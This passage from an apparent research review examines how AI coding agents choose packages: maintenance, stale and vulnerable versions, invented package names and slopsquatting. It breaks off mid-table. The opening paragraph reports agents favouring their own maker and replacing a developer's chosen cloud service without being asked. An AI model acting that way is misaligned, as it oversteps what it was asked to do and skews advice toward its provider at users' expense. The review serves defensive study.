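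The evidence of self-preference is stronger when the question is which language model a project should use. Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 of its answers. Kimi K3 recommended its own maker in 57% of its Chinese answers but in none of its English ones. An agent may also override a developer's earlier choice. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models replaced a cloud service in existing code without being asked.

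Ong and Vikati got those results by asking three agents the same 60 questions in English and in Chinese, without mentioning China. They chose twelve categories in which a Chinese vendor competes seriously with the usual Western one.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of picks from China's domestic vendors, English | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| The same share, Chinese | 19.8% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
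| Top pick differs between languages | 30.4% | 47.2% | 60.9% |
| Top pick differs between two runs of the same prompt | 20.7% | 29.6% | 34.9% |

The last row matters because these agents often change their choices anyway. Language accounts for perhaps ten points of Claude's 30.4%, and more for the other two agents. The shift toward Chinese vendors is far too large to be noise, and it is often sensible. For example, Google's push notification service doesn't reach Android phones in mainland China, so an agent that infers from the language where users live will suggest something else. The guess can be wrong, since a developer writing in Chinese may be building an app for customers in Canada.

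### Whether agents look at maintenance

None of these results show an agent checking whether anyone still maintains the package. The evidence on maintenance is mostly about which packages models name, and the best of it comes from older models without tools.

Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, turned Stack Overflow questions into 419,128 coding prompts for four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They then looked up the packages the models named in npm, Packagist (for PHP) and CPAN (for Perl), where owners can mark a package as deprecated or abandoned. Between 2.59% and 4.69% of the packages had been marked this way, depending on the model. Half the prompts explicitly demanded one package or five, which may have led the models to name more obscure packages than they otherwise would have.

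The share of abandoned packages could well be higher, because an owner who loses interest may never mark the package as abandoned. Li and Gao describe a related danger with caman, an npm package that still had 433 weekly downloads. Code generated by GPT-4o-mini referred to the project's website, camanjs.com, but the domain had expired and anyone could buy it. A buyer could then serve malicious code to any application that loaded a file from that domain.

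A smaller study, *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025), is more reassuring. It gave six models 112 Python questions and examined the 47 third-party libraries in the answers. The median library had 6,962 GitHub stars, was almost eight years old and scored 23 out of 30 on SourceRank, a rating of quality and development activity. The researchers conclude that models tend to choose well-maintained libraries. But the medians can be high even if a few of the packages are abandoned, and a library keeps its age and most of its stars after its maintainers leave. Python-dateutil, for example, would have done well on both measures during the two years when it had no release.

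Models are especially likely to miss a recent deprecation. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) explains that an old tool may have ten years of tutorials and code, while its replacement has only six months of announcements and new documentation. This explanation comes from a developer advocate, and the article does not measure how often models miss deprecations. The explanation is compatible with the decline of Redux and Jest in Amplifying's results, since developers had been writing about the alternatives to those tools for years.

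An agent with a shell can look up packages in the registry instead of relying on memory. Sharma and colleagues recorded agents doing this, including with `npm view`. They were studying whether agents choose current versions, but the command's output also lists a package's maintainers, the age of its latest release and any deprecation notice. `npm install` also prints a warning for deprecated packages. An agent may therefore see useful facts about maintenance without having looked for them. It is unknown how often it changes its choice because of them.

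Looking up a package's latest version doesn't show whether it is still maintained. An abandoned package still has a latest version, and a project that uses it appears to be up to date. *MALTA* (2026) calls this "terminal lag", meaning that development has stopped and there is no update to install. It warns that organizations that judge dependencies by how far they lag behind the latest version will overlook abandoned packages and flag healthy ones that release often. Sharma and colleagues' tool for blocking old versions would accept an abandoned package if the agent requested its final release. Counting known vulnerabilities, as Singla and colleagues did, can also miss abandoned packages, because people may have stopped looking for flaws in them.

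| Signal | What it can reveal | Existing measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecation notice | The owner advises against using the package | Li and Gao checked packages named by four models without tools |
| Date of the last release | Whether fixes are still coming out | Latendresse and colleagues measured release frequency for 47 libraries |
| Archived repository | The owner has closed the project to changes | None found for agents' choices |
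| Number of maintainers | Whether the project depends on one person | None found for agents' choices |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | Security practices and recent activity | Scores for whole registries, but none found for agents' choices |

No published experiment appears to have offered an agent two equivalent packages, one maintained and one abandoned, and recorded which it installed. Nor does anyone seem to have counted how often agents look at any of these signals before adding a package. Researchers could easily fill part of this gap by checking whether each of the 1,119 packages that Twist and Zhang found was deprecated, archived or long without a release on the day the agent added it. The human pull requests in AIDev would provide a rough comparison. This would show how well agents choose, but researchers would need full transcripts to see whether the agents had checked maintenance first.

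Agents would also need judgment to use the signals well. The Scorecard rates a repository from 0 to 10 on 18 metrics, including one called Maintained. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites a study in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0 on that metric. An agent that refused them all would rule out about three quarters of the registry, including small packages that work and rarely need changing. Counting past vulnerabilities can also mislead. *DCI* (2026) discusses an analysis that linked higher Scorecard ratings to more reported vulnerabilities, apparently because popular projects with good practices also attract more scrutiny.

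### Popularity as a substitute for checking

An agent that takes the best-known package gets some protection without checking anything. The package almost certainly exists and does roughly what its name suggests. Many people will notice if it breaks, and public explanations of its bugs are more likely to be in the model's training data. Twist and colleagues list further advantages, such as faster prototyping and code that more developers can understand. For a small project, these benefits may outweigh those of a slightly better but obscure alternative.

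Popularity is a poor guide to whether a package is still maintained, because existing projects keep downloading a package long after its releases stop, as they did with python-dateutil. It is also a poor guide to how many people maintain a package or whether it suits the task.

When many projects share one default, their risks become linked. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 projects need a date parser, and each available parser has a 1% chance per year of a serious compromise. If every project uses the same parser, there is a 1% chance each year that all 10,000 are affected at once. If they divide evenly among ten parsers, the chance that at least one parser is compromised rises to about 9.6%, but an incident would usually affect only 1,000 projects. The expected number of affected projects is 100 a year in both cases.

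If a project faces the same 1% risk with any parser, neither its owner nor its agent has a reason to avoid the common default. But an incident in a shared default does more harm, because thousands of teams need fixes and help on the same day. In practice, the risk differs between packages, since a popular one attracts more attackers and more scrutiny.

Coding agents could strengthen these defaults over time. Ong and Vikati argue that a single model's training data may shape a tool's market share. Ong describes a cycle in which agents recommend a popular tool, developers publish more code that uses it, and later models learn the preference from that code. Ong acknowledges that nobody has measured the whole cycle. In Amplifying's own results, the top answer changed in six categories between the February study and Fable 5's results in July, which suggests that the cycle doesn't simply lock in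 the current favorites. For database libraries, Drizzle replaced SQLModel.

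## Which version the agent writes down

After choosing a package, an agent either writes a version number or lets the package manager pick one. If the agent writes the number, it either recalled it from training data or looked it up during the task.

### Recall and lookup

A model recalls versions much as it recalls package names. This favors old releases, because a version from 2023 has had years to appear in tutorials, manifests and forum answers, while last month's release appears in almost none. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a test where ten models, working without tools, labeled each import with a version. Requests, a Python package for fetching web pages, has more than fifty published versions, but 75% of the labels for it were 2.31.0.

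Models with more recent training data don't necessarily choose more recent versions. The median version that Qwen3.5-397B named came out in June 2023, 31 months before the model's training cutoff. Across the ten models, this lag ranged from 9 to 31 months. Both ends of the range are uncertain because the researchers got those two models' cutoff dates by asking the models. The lag for GPT-5.4, whose cutoff date didn't come from asking the model, was about 16 months.

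An agent with a shell can have a package manager look up the version, using a command such as `uv add requests`, or it can query the registry itself. For Java packages, it can download `maven-metadata.xml`, the file where Maven Central lists a package's versions.

Even when an agent looks up a version, it can end up with an old one. In two runs that Sharma and colleagues recorded, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash queried a Maven search service whose outdated index listed old releases of two packages as the newest. In another run, the model found that the latest MySQL connector was 26.7.0, the first release under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

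### How often agents declare an old release

Sharma and colleagues gave two coding agents 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems. They built each task around one of its ecosystem's ten most downloaded packages, but the prompts didn't mention any dependency. One Python task asked for a project that does "heavy numerical array and matrix computations", which an agent could build on NumPy or write from scratch.

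Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried each task three times. The researchers left out runs in which the agent never declared the expected package (34 for Opus, 40 for DeepSeek) and one DeepSeek run that timed out. They called a declaration stale if it excluded the latest stable release as of 2 October 2026. The table shows the results without their blocking tool. Switching the tool on brought more than 90% of stale runs up to date.

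| Ecosystem | Usual source of the version | Stale, Opus 5.5 | Stale, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | Memory | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | Maven Central for Opus, often memory for DeepSeek | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | `cargo add` | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | `go get` | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | `uv add` | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | `npm install` or `npm view` | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
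| **All six** | | **42 of 146 (29%)** | **54 of 139 (39%)** |
| **Without GitHub Actions** | | **12 of 116 (10%)** | **24 of 109 (22%)** |

The overall rates depend heavily on each ecosystem having ten tasks. GitHub Actions accounts for most of the stale runs, and without it the rates fall to about 10% and 22%. A team whose agent adds Python packages with `uv add` might see almost no stale declarations outside its workflow files. The npm result is weaker evidence, because the agents declared the expected package in only about three of the ten npm tasks.

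A GitHub Actions workflow is a file listing steps for GitHub to run, such as downloading the code and testing it. Many steps use an "action" from another repository, and the workflow gives the action's version after an @ sign. No package manager command adds these lines, so both agents typed them from memory. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1.

In the Maven tasks, the agent that looked versions up more often had fewer stale runs. Opus downloaded the version list from Maven Central in 24 of 30 runs. DeepSeek queried Maven Central in 14, mostly for the version of the web framework Spring Boot, and wrote other libraries' versions from memory. It declared version 5.11.4 of the testing library JUnit Jupiter in all three runs of one task, when the latest release was 6.1.3. The agents differed in both model and harness, so the experiment doesn't show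 which difference led Opus to look up versions more often.

Nobody gave the same tasks to human developers. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which 81.5% of software systems had outdated dependencies, but those had usually gone out of date after someone added them. The agents in this experiment declared versions that were already old. Bots such as Dependabot can update these versions, but only after a developer has pushed the code, and the project may have run on them by then.

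### Old versions chosen on purpose

Some of the stale declarations were sensible. Both agents chose version 0.24 of the Go package golang.org/x/tools because later releases need a newer version of Go than the test machine had. Another task required a Kotlin project that would run on JDK 7, a very old version of Java's development kit. In most runs the agents chose Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21 for compatibility. DeepSeek found its version by building the project with successively older Kotlin releases.

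Opus had only 12 stale runs outside GitHub Actions, so a few deliberate choices can account for a large share of them. The golang.org/x/tools task probably explains all three stale Go runs, and Kotlin two or three of the six stale Maven runs. If so, five or six of the 12 were deliberate, and Opus declared an old version by mistake in only 5% or 6% of its runs outside GitHub Actions.

The measure can also be too lenient. It counts a declaration such as `pandas>=2` as up to date because the range allows the latest release, and the agents wrote a few such ranges by hand. Rhodes's objection to the open-ended LiteLLM entry also applies to these ranges. An agent could avoid stale versions entirely by never setting an upper limit, but its users might not want that.

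### Version labels that can move

The `v4` in `actions/checkout@v4` is a tag, a label that the action's maintainers can move to a different commit. They normally move it to each new release in the 4.x series, so it works like a version range. Someone who takes over the repository could move the tag to malicious code, and every workflow that uses it would run that code the next time it started. A workflow can instead give the commit's SHA, a long identifier calculated from the commit's contents, which always refers to the same code.

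Sharma and colleagues report that both agents wrote floating major tags in these tasks, so apparently neither pinned the expected action to a commit SHA in any of the 60 runs. The agents switched to SHAs only after the blocking tool suggested them. The sample is small, covering ten popular actions.

Evidence from real projects is harder to find. Sharma and colleagues recommend immutable references for Docker images and Go modules too, citing *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026). That study used a language model to look for "security smells", patterns that suggest a risk, in 16,112 file changes from AIDev pull requests. However, its research questions are broader, such as which smells are most common and how many apparent secrets in the code are genuine. Movable tags may well be among those smells, but that wouldn't necessarily tell us what share of agents' references are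 immutable.

### Known vulnerabilities in recalled versions

A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable. An agent that pinned python-dateutil 2.9.0 in late November 2026 would have chosen a stale version, but ecosyste.ms had listed no advisories for the package that spring. The latest release can also have a published vulnerability that its maintainers haven't fixed yet. Sharma and colleagues justify their focus on staleness with a 2015 study that found systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. That is a correlation, and teams that neglect updates may neglect other precautions too. Installing every release immediately is also risky, so some organizations wait a few days.

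Wang and colleagues checked for known vulnerabilities directly. They gave 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had no tools and answered each question with code twice, once with a version in a comment beside each import and once with a separate `requirements.txt`.

The format strongly affected whether a model gave a version. GPT-5.4 gave one for 95% of library uses in the comment format but only 6% in the manifest. Earlier research cited by Twist and Zhang found that models without tools rarely discuss versions. Omitting the version makes installations less repeatable but keeps an old version number out of the manifest.

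In the comment format, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model, included at least one library version with a known CVE. Between 72% and 91% of the CVEs were public before the model's training cutoff, but the model didn't use that information when writing the version number. Telling models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped. Putting an already checked version of each library in the prompt reduced the share of affected tasks to between 10.9% and 27.6%.

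These percentages are higher than a typical project should expect, because the study included only libraries with at least one recorded CVE. Libraries without CVEs can't be used to test whether a model avoids vulnerable versions, but excluding them means the results don't measure how often a random task would contain one.

The results also include versions that the models never wrote. When a model gave no version, Wang and colleagues substituted the latest release as of February 2026 and checked it for CVEs. GPT-5.4 wrote about 176 versions in its manifests, but they counted 427 vulnerable versions for those manifests, so at least about 251 must have come from the substitution.

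The substitution affects the comment format too. The most common vulnerable version there was Django 6.0.1, which appeared 400 times across all ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the training cutoffs of nine of the models, so the models can't have recalled most of those entries from training. A developer who installed the latest Django at the time of the snapshot would have got the same vulnerable release.

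Despite these problems, the evidence that models recall vulnerable versions is fairly strong. Requests 2.31.0 and Django REST framework 3.14.0 are also among the most common vulnerable versions, and models did write those numbers themselves. Wang and colleagues report that 63% to 75% of the vulnerable versions had a critical or high severity rating, compared with 29% of all Python vulnerability records. Part of that difference may arise because an old version can have several CVEs, and a single severe CVE is probably enough to give it a high rating.

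### Known vulnerabilities in agents' pull requests

Agents with tools chose vulnerable versions much less often in real projects. *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) checked the dependencies that agents and humans added or updated in AIDev pull requests, using only advisories that were already public at the time.

| | Agents | Humans |
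|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable versions for which a fix existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable versions that needed a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable dependencies removed or fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net change in vulnerable dependencies | 98 more | 1,316 fewer |

For most of the agents' vulnerable choices, checking an advisory database would have found both the vulnerability and a version that fixed it. However, 340 of the 924 choices needed a new major version to get the fix. This could be because agents recalled versions several years old, or because they kept an old major version that the rest of the project depended on, as in the Kotlin example.

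The agents added 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they removed, a net increase of about one for every 540 dependency changes. Humans removed about three vulnerable dependencies for every one they added.

Singla and colleagues' warning about unmatched tasks applies here. If maintainers did the security upgrades themselves and gave agents new features to build, humans would remove more vulnerable dependencies than agents even if both chose versions equally well. Pull request sizes suggest that the work did differ. The median number of added lines was similar for both, but a quarter of the human pull requests added at least 534 lines, compared with 254 for agents.

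Like the additions, the 924 vulnerable choices may not all be separate decisions. A range in a manifest may also allow a vulnerable version while the package manager installs a patched one. However, the results depend less on early Codex than most AIDev averages do, because Codex made only 23.6% of the agents' dependency changes, behind Copilot with 33.5% and Devin with 29.6%.

The agents did slightly better on severity. Of the vulnerabilities they introduced, 12.0% were critical, compared with 23.3% for humans. But humans also fixed far more critical vulnerabilities than the agents did, 850 compared with 229.

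The two vulnerability studies differ on how often a fix requires a major upgrade. Wang and colleagues found a release without CVEs in the same major version for only 63 of 1,289 vulnerable versions, which would make a major upgrade necessary about 95% of the time. Singla and colleagues put that share at 36.8% for agents. They studied different packages, mostly from npm, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Until someone reconciles the two figures, a developer should check the specific package before assuming that a smaller upgrade won't be enough.

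### From a recalled version to an advisory

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model wrote working code that imports `cryptography`, a widely used Python encryption package, and labeled the import with version 41.0.3. That version exists on PyPI and installs without an error, but it has seven CVEs.

An agent could find this out by sending the package name and version to OSV. One of the advisories that apply is CVE-2023-49083, from November 2023, which describes a flaw that can crash a program when it loads certificates in the PKCS7 format. Version 41.0.6 fixes the flaw.

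The agent then has to decide how the advisory affects the project. If the program accepts PKCS7 files from strangers, an attacker could crash it. If it only encrypts local backups, this flaw probably doesn't matter, although the other six might. Moving to 41.0.6 fixes one CVE, so the agent needs to read all seven advisories and choose a version with every fix. It should then run the project's tests again, because a later version may have changed functions the code uses.

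Running `uv add cryptography` would have avoided the old version number. The agent should still check the version it gets, since the Django example shows that the latest release can also have a CVE.

Whether a version counts as vulnerable also depends on the date of the check. Singla and colleagues wouldn't count CVE-2023-49083 against a pull request from October 2023, before the CVE was published, but a researcher who used a 2026 database and ignored publication dates would.

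### Why the percentages differ so much

The three main studies report rates from 2.46% to 55.7%, but they measured different things.

| | Sharma and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Versions that exclude the latest release | Versions with a known CVE | Versions with a published advisory |
| Percentage of | Runs | Tasks | Dependencies added or updated |
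| Access to tools | Shell and registries | None | Varied by agent |
| Packages | The most downloaded in six ecosystems | Python libraries with a CVE on record | Any in the projects' manifests |
| Date of the check | October 2026 | February 2026 | Date of each pull request |
| Result | 29% and 39% | 36.7% to 55.7% | 2.46% |

Counting tasks gives a higher percentage than counting dependencies because a single vulnerable library makes the whole task count as vulnerable. The difference was modest in Wang and colleagues' data, where 40.5% of library versions and 46.2% of tasks were vulnerable for GPT-5.4 in the comment format. It can be larger when a change includes many packages. If each new dependency had an independent 2.46% chance of being vulnerable, a pull request that added ten would have a 22% chance of including at least one vulnerable dependency.

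The choice of libraries probably matters more. GPT-5.4 left out 94% of the versions in the manifest format, so its results mostly reflect the latest releases, but 22% of its library versions still counted as vulnerable. An agent that always looked up the latest release might therefore get a result near 22% in this study, nine times the rate that Singla and colleagues found in pull requests. Recall alone can't explain most of the gap between the two studies.

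Access to tools has a clearer effect on staleness. Without tools, models typically named Python package versions at least nine months older than their training data. With a shell, the two agents that Sharma and colleagues tested had no stale declarations in 44 Python runs. The models and tasks differed, but the transcripts show the agents using `uv add`.

No study has measured both stale versions and known vulnerabilities in the same runs. Sharma and colleagues published their transcripts and the resulting manifests, so someone could check each declared version against the advisories that existed on the day of the run. This would show how many of the 96 stale runs, and how many of the up-to-date ones, declared a version with a known vulnerability.

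### Versions that don't exist

Models sometimes write version numbers that no maintainer released. Wang and colleagues found 2,757 of these in the comment format, about 14% of the roughly 20,000 versions the models wrote. Many look plausible. For example, several models specified opencv-python 4.8.0, but that package uses four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76.

If an agent invents a version number, the package manager can't find that version and the installation fails. That wastes time, but an agent with a shell sees the error and can choose again. A vulnerable version is harder to notice because it installs normally. An invented package name is more dangerous than an invented version because an attacker can register the name, while normally only a package's maintainers can publish new versions of it.

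Real versions can also fail to install. Many old Python packages need the distutils module, which Python 3.12 removed. On one set of tasks, 91% of the code from DeepSeek-V3.2 installed and passed a check for mismatched functions under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12. For tasks that had failed to install, Wang and colleagues then replaced the chosen versions with nearby releases, without changing the code. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of cases, depending on the model.

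Two security companies report higher rates of invented versions. In *State of Dependency Management 2025*, Plate and Compagna (2025) of Endor Labs report that 34% of the versions they tested didn't exist and 49% had known vulnerabilities, so only about one in five was safe. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*, the vulnerable share ranged from 44% to 49% depending on the model. Endor Labs' summary doesn't give the prompts, the models or the number of versions tested. Endor Labs also reports that tools made the agents' choices three times safer, a finding it benefits from because it sells security tools. This implies that the main figures describe models without lookup tools.

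Sonatype, which also sells dependency tools, explains its method in more detail. Its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* reports that 27.76% of a leading model's upgrade recommendations named versions that didn't exist. For *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, the company gave seven models about 37,000 package versions from business applications and asked what to upgrade each one to. The models had no access to live data. Invented versions fell from about a quarter of answers in older models to about 6% in the best newer ones. Over the same period, advice to keep the current version rose from about 17% to 33%.

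Sonatype attributes the improvement more to caution than to better recall of versions, but its own figures suggest that caution explains only part of it. Among answers that recommended a change, the share of invented versions fell from about 30% to 9%. The newer models may have avoided the packages they were most likely to get wrong, but they also seem to have become better at naming real versions. Sonatype also found that 93% to 95% of the recommendations to keep the current version were for versions without known vulnerabilities, so most of that advice did no obvious harm.

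The company's totals for remaining vulnerabilities are less reliable because they conflict. In one place, it says that following all of a model's recommendations leaves about 4,100 to 4,200 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities for the newest models. In another, it puts the same total at no less than 10,830 for every model.

Sonatype also tested whether a lookup tool helps, using 397 packages that models had found difficult. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, invented versions in 88.9% of its answers without the tool and 6.8% with it. It had already invented versions for more than half of these packages, which inflated the first figure. Opus 4.6 invented versions in 32.0% of its answers without the tool, and Sonatype didn't report testing it with the tool. Sonatype was testing its own product, but the result fits what Sharma and colleagues saw with ordinary package manager commands, which are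 free.

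## Package names that are invented, misspelled or planted

An invented package name is riskier than an invented version number, because anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm. Neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026).

An agent that needs a date parser could ask for a package that doesn't exist. This error is called a package hallucination, and registering such a name in advance as an attack is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining that term in April 2025. The agent could also ask for a lookalike, such as python3-dateutil, a fake package from 2019. Or it could choose a package that an attacker built to appeal to coding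 agents, in which case the name it asks for is correct.

An attacker can publish a package under an invented name at any time, so an install command that fails harmlessly one day can run malware the next.

### Why models invent plausible names

Package names follow patterns, and a language model can continue a pattern whether or not the resulting package exists. Churilov reproduces an answer in which Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded two JavaScript packages, `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node` and `@opentelemetry/auto`, but only the first exists. Other errors come from real code. Programs that use the Ember framework import modules such as `@ember/service`, which ship only inside Ember's main package, but models also write commands to install them separately.

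This kind of error is easy to make in Python because a package's import name can differ from its registry name. Code imports python-dateutil as `dateutil` and the image library Pillow as `PIL`. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that turns the import path `google.protobuf` into the install name `google-protobuf`, which wasn't on PyPI's list of packages.

These errors are useful to attackers because models repeat them, which makes it possible to predict which names to register. Churilov found 104 names that all five models in the study had invented. They made up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A popular model can give the same wrong name to thousands of users, whereas a typing slip usually affects only the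 person who made it.

### Invented names in 2024 and 2026

Most research on the subject builds on a study that Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. By Churilov's account, they generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names in total, and 81% of those names were each produced by only one model.

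In April 2026 Churilov gave the same kind of test to five newer models, using 39,969 of Spracklen and colleagues' prompts. About half the prompts came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. They were split equally between Python and JavaScript. Each model answered each prompt once, without tools. Churilov published the results in May, then replaced all the figures in November after checking the names against the live registries.

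| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented name | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
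| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented package mentions but the lowest share of answers that contain one, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. About 3.1% of the answers where it did write code contained an invented name. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it might do better at a higher one.

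DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, was about as accurate as the closed models, so the large gap of 2024 has disappeared at this level. The closed models have improved little, if at all. Their rates of invented names look slightly lower than the 2024 commercial average, but the November revision reduced every model's rate by about a fifth, and nobody has applied the same correction to the 2024 results. Most of the reduction came from no longer counting correct Python imports as invented packages. Churilov's earlier method, closer to that of Spracklen and colleagues, gives 4.61% to 6.08% for the same five models.

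The rate also depends on the prompts. It was 2.28% to 3.10% of mentions for the two sets of Stack Overflow prompts and 4.79% to 5.44% for the prompts written by a model. Hillah and colleagues found almost no invented imports when they gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python problems. They describe slopsquatting as more of a risk in rare cases than in typical ones.

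Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which invented a package name in 5.11% of its Python answers in Churilov's study. BigCodeBench may call for better-known libraries than Churilov's prompts do. Churilov's figures also count some correct imports as inventions, because the list that matches import names to packages covers only about 1,157 names. But Churilov's software looked for only two forms of install command, so it probably missed some invented names. For ordinary work with popular Python libraries, the real rate may be well below 5%.

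### How many invented names someone registers

Churilov found that 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months. One of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the code in the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register names to keep them from attackers, so the number of attacks is unknown.

If registrations were spread evenly across the invented names, roughly three in 10,000 answers would name a package that someone later registered. An attacker would do better to register the most common names, but only one of the 104 names that all five models invented had since been registered, and its package was empty.

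Registry rules stop outsiders from registering some of these names. Four of the 16 shared npm names are in Ember's scope, where outsiders can't publish. PyPI's security team reported that outsiders could register only 41 of the PyPI names on Churilov's earlier, longer list, because the registry prohibits or merges the others.

The list of shared names became public by accident on 30 April, which let Churilov test whether publication attracts registrations. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of the 87 published names, while 2 of 101 similar unpublished names were registered. This is only weak evidence that publication is harmless, because the groups were too small to reliably detect an increase from 1% to anything below about 10.5%, and the archived list had been downloaded only 20 times.

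At least 23 of the names that the models suggested in Churilov's test had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed.

### What a failed install reveals

In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation for MikroORM, a database library, and running `npx mikro-orm-esm`. The npx command downloads a package from npm and runs it immediately. This package didn't exist, so npm returned a 404 error.

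A 404 error means that the registry had no package under that name at that moment. It doesn't identify the right package, and somebody could register the name an hour later. An agent with a shell sees the error and can search for the correct package, but it can also guess another name. If that name installs, the agent may treat the problem as solved.

npx returns an error only while a package name is unregistered and therefore harmless. Once someone registers the name, npx shows the package and its version and asks whether to proceed. Eriksen points out that nothing in this prompt distinguishes malware from a legitimate tool.

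Python's error messages can lead to a similar mistake. If Pillow isn't installed, Python reports that there is no module named `PIL`. An agent that copies this name into an install command requests `pil`, a different package, from PyPI. The installation may succeed, and only a later test would show that the module is still missing. By then, any harmful code in the package may already have run.

Checking whether a name exists doesn't show whether it once belonged to malware. PyPI had removed the ten malicious packages in Churilov's data, so looking up their names returns an error. npm had replaced its 13 with harmless placeholders, so those names still exist.

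Agents can look up package names before installing anything, as Sharma and colleagues saw them do with `npm view`. But Churilov and the other researchers who measured invented names tested models that couldn't query a registry. Churilov says agents with access to retrieval might eliminate these hallucinations. No published study appears to have given the same prompts to an agent with a shell and counted how many invented names it tried to install.

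### Wrong names that already exist

A registry lookup also can't show that an existing package is the right one. In *Names Can Hurt* (August 2026), Raj and Sahu argue that this problem affects about half of the package names that small local models hallucinate. They gave 300 handwritten Python prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and sent most of its failures to Llama 3.3 70B. A program around the models extracted the package names, looked them up on PyPI, and had a classifier assess the ones that existed. The models didn't query PyPI themselves.

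The program flagged 179 of 823 package names as hallucinated. Of these, 89 returned a 404 error. The other 90 were already on PyPI, and Raj and Sahu describe them as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

Much of this half is probably correct code. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and Python programs have to write `PIL` to use Pillow. Another 18 flags come from `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are also the import names of real projects. The program had a list matching import names to packages but used it only after a 404 error, so it never checked these names against the list. Up to 54 of the 90 flags could therefore be valid imports, which would leave 36 suspicious ones, or 20% of all flags.

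Those 36 aren't all squats either. The classifier relied mainly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it had a GitHub link. PyPI's public interface usually doesn't give the number of maintainers, so small legitimate packages can look suspicious. Raj and Sahu say they didn't check each package by hand.

The argument against relying on existence checks still holds. Running `pip install camelot` fetches whatever is registered as camelot, but the PDF library people usually want is called camelot-py. To judge a name, a checker needs to know whether the code imports it or asks a package manager to install it.

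Some invented names are also lookalikes. Of the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, 54 differ by a single character from a registered package. Some of these could catch both people who mistype a real name and people whose agents invent one. The overlap is less alarming than the count suggests, because PyPI and npm together have about five million names, and the nearest match may be an obscure package that nobody meant to install.

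A package's age and author can help an agent judge names that exist. Hillah and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts about niche or invented libraries. Their detector raised ten flags on registered packages that a simple lookup would have accepted, but only two packages were involved. It estimated a chance of about 30% that each name was hallucinated or registered by an attacker, and the researchers stress that both may be legitimate young projects. An agent could reasonably ask the user about a flagged package, since blocking every new package with few details would also block many legitimate ones.

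### Defenses inside the model

The model's developer or operator can try to stop it from writing a wrong name. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Djire, Barr and colleagues compared seven methods that don't require retraining. They tested eight small open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on 1,000 requests in each of four languages. The models had no tools and only had to list useful packages.

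The best method on average was retrieval, which searches a package registry for five relevant entries and adds them to the prompt. It lowered the average share of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%, but the result depended heavily on the language.

| Language | Invented names, ordinary generation | With retrieval | Models that did worse with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
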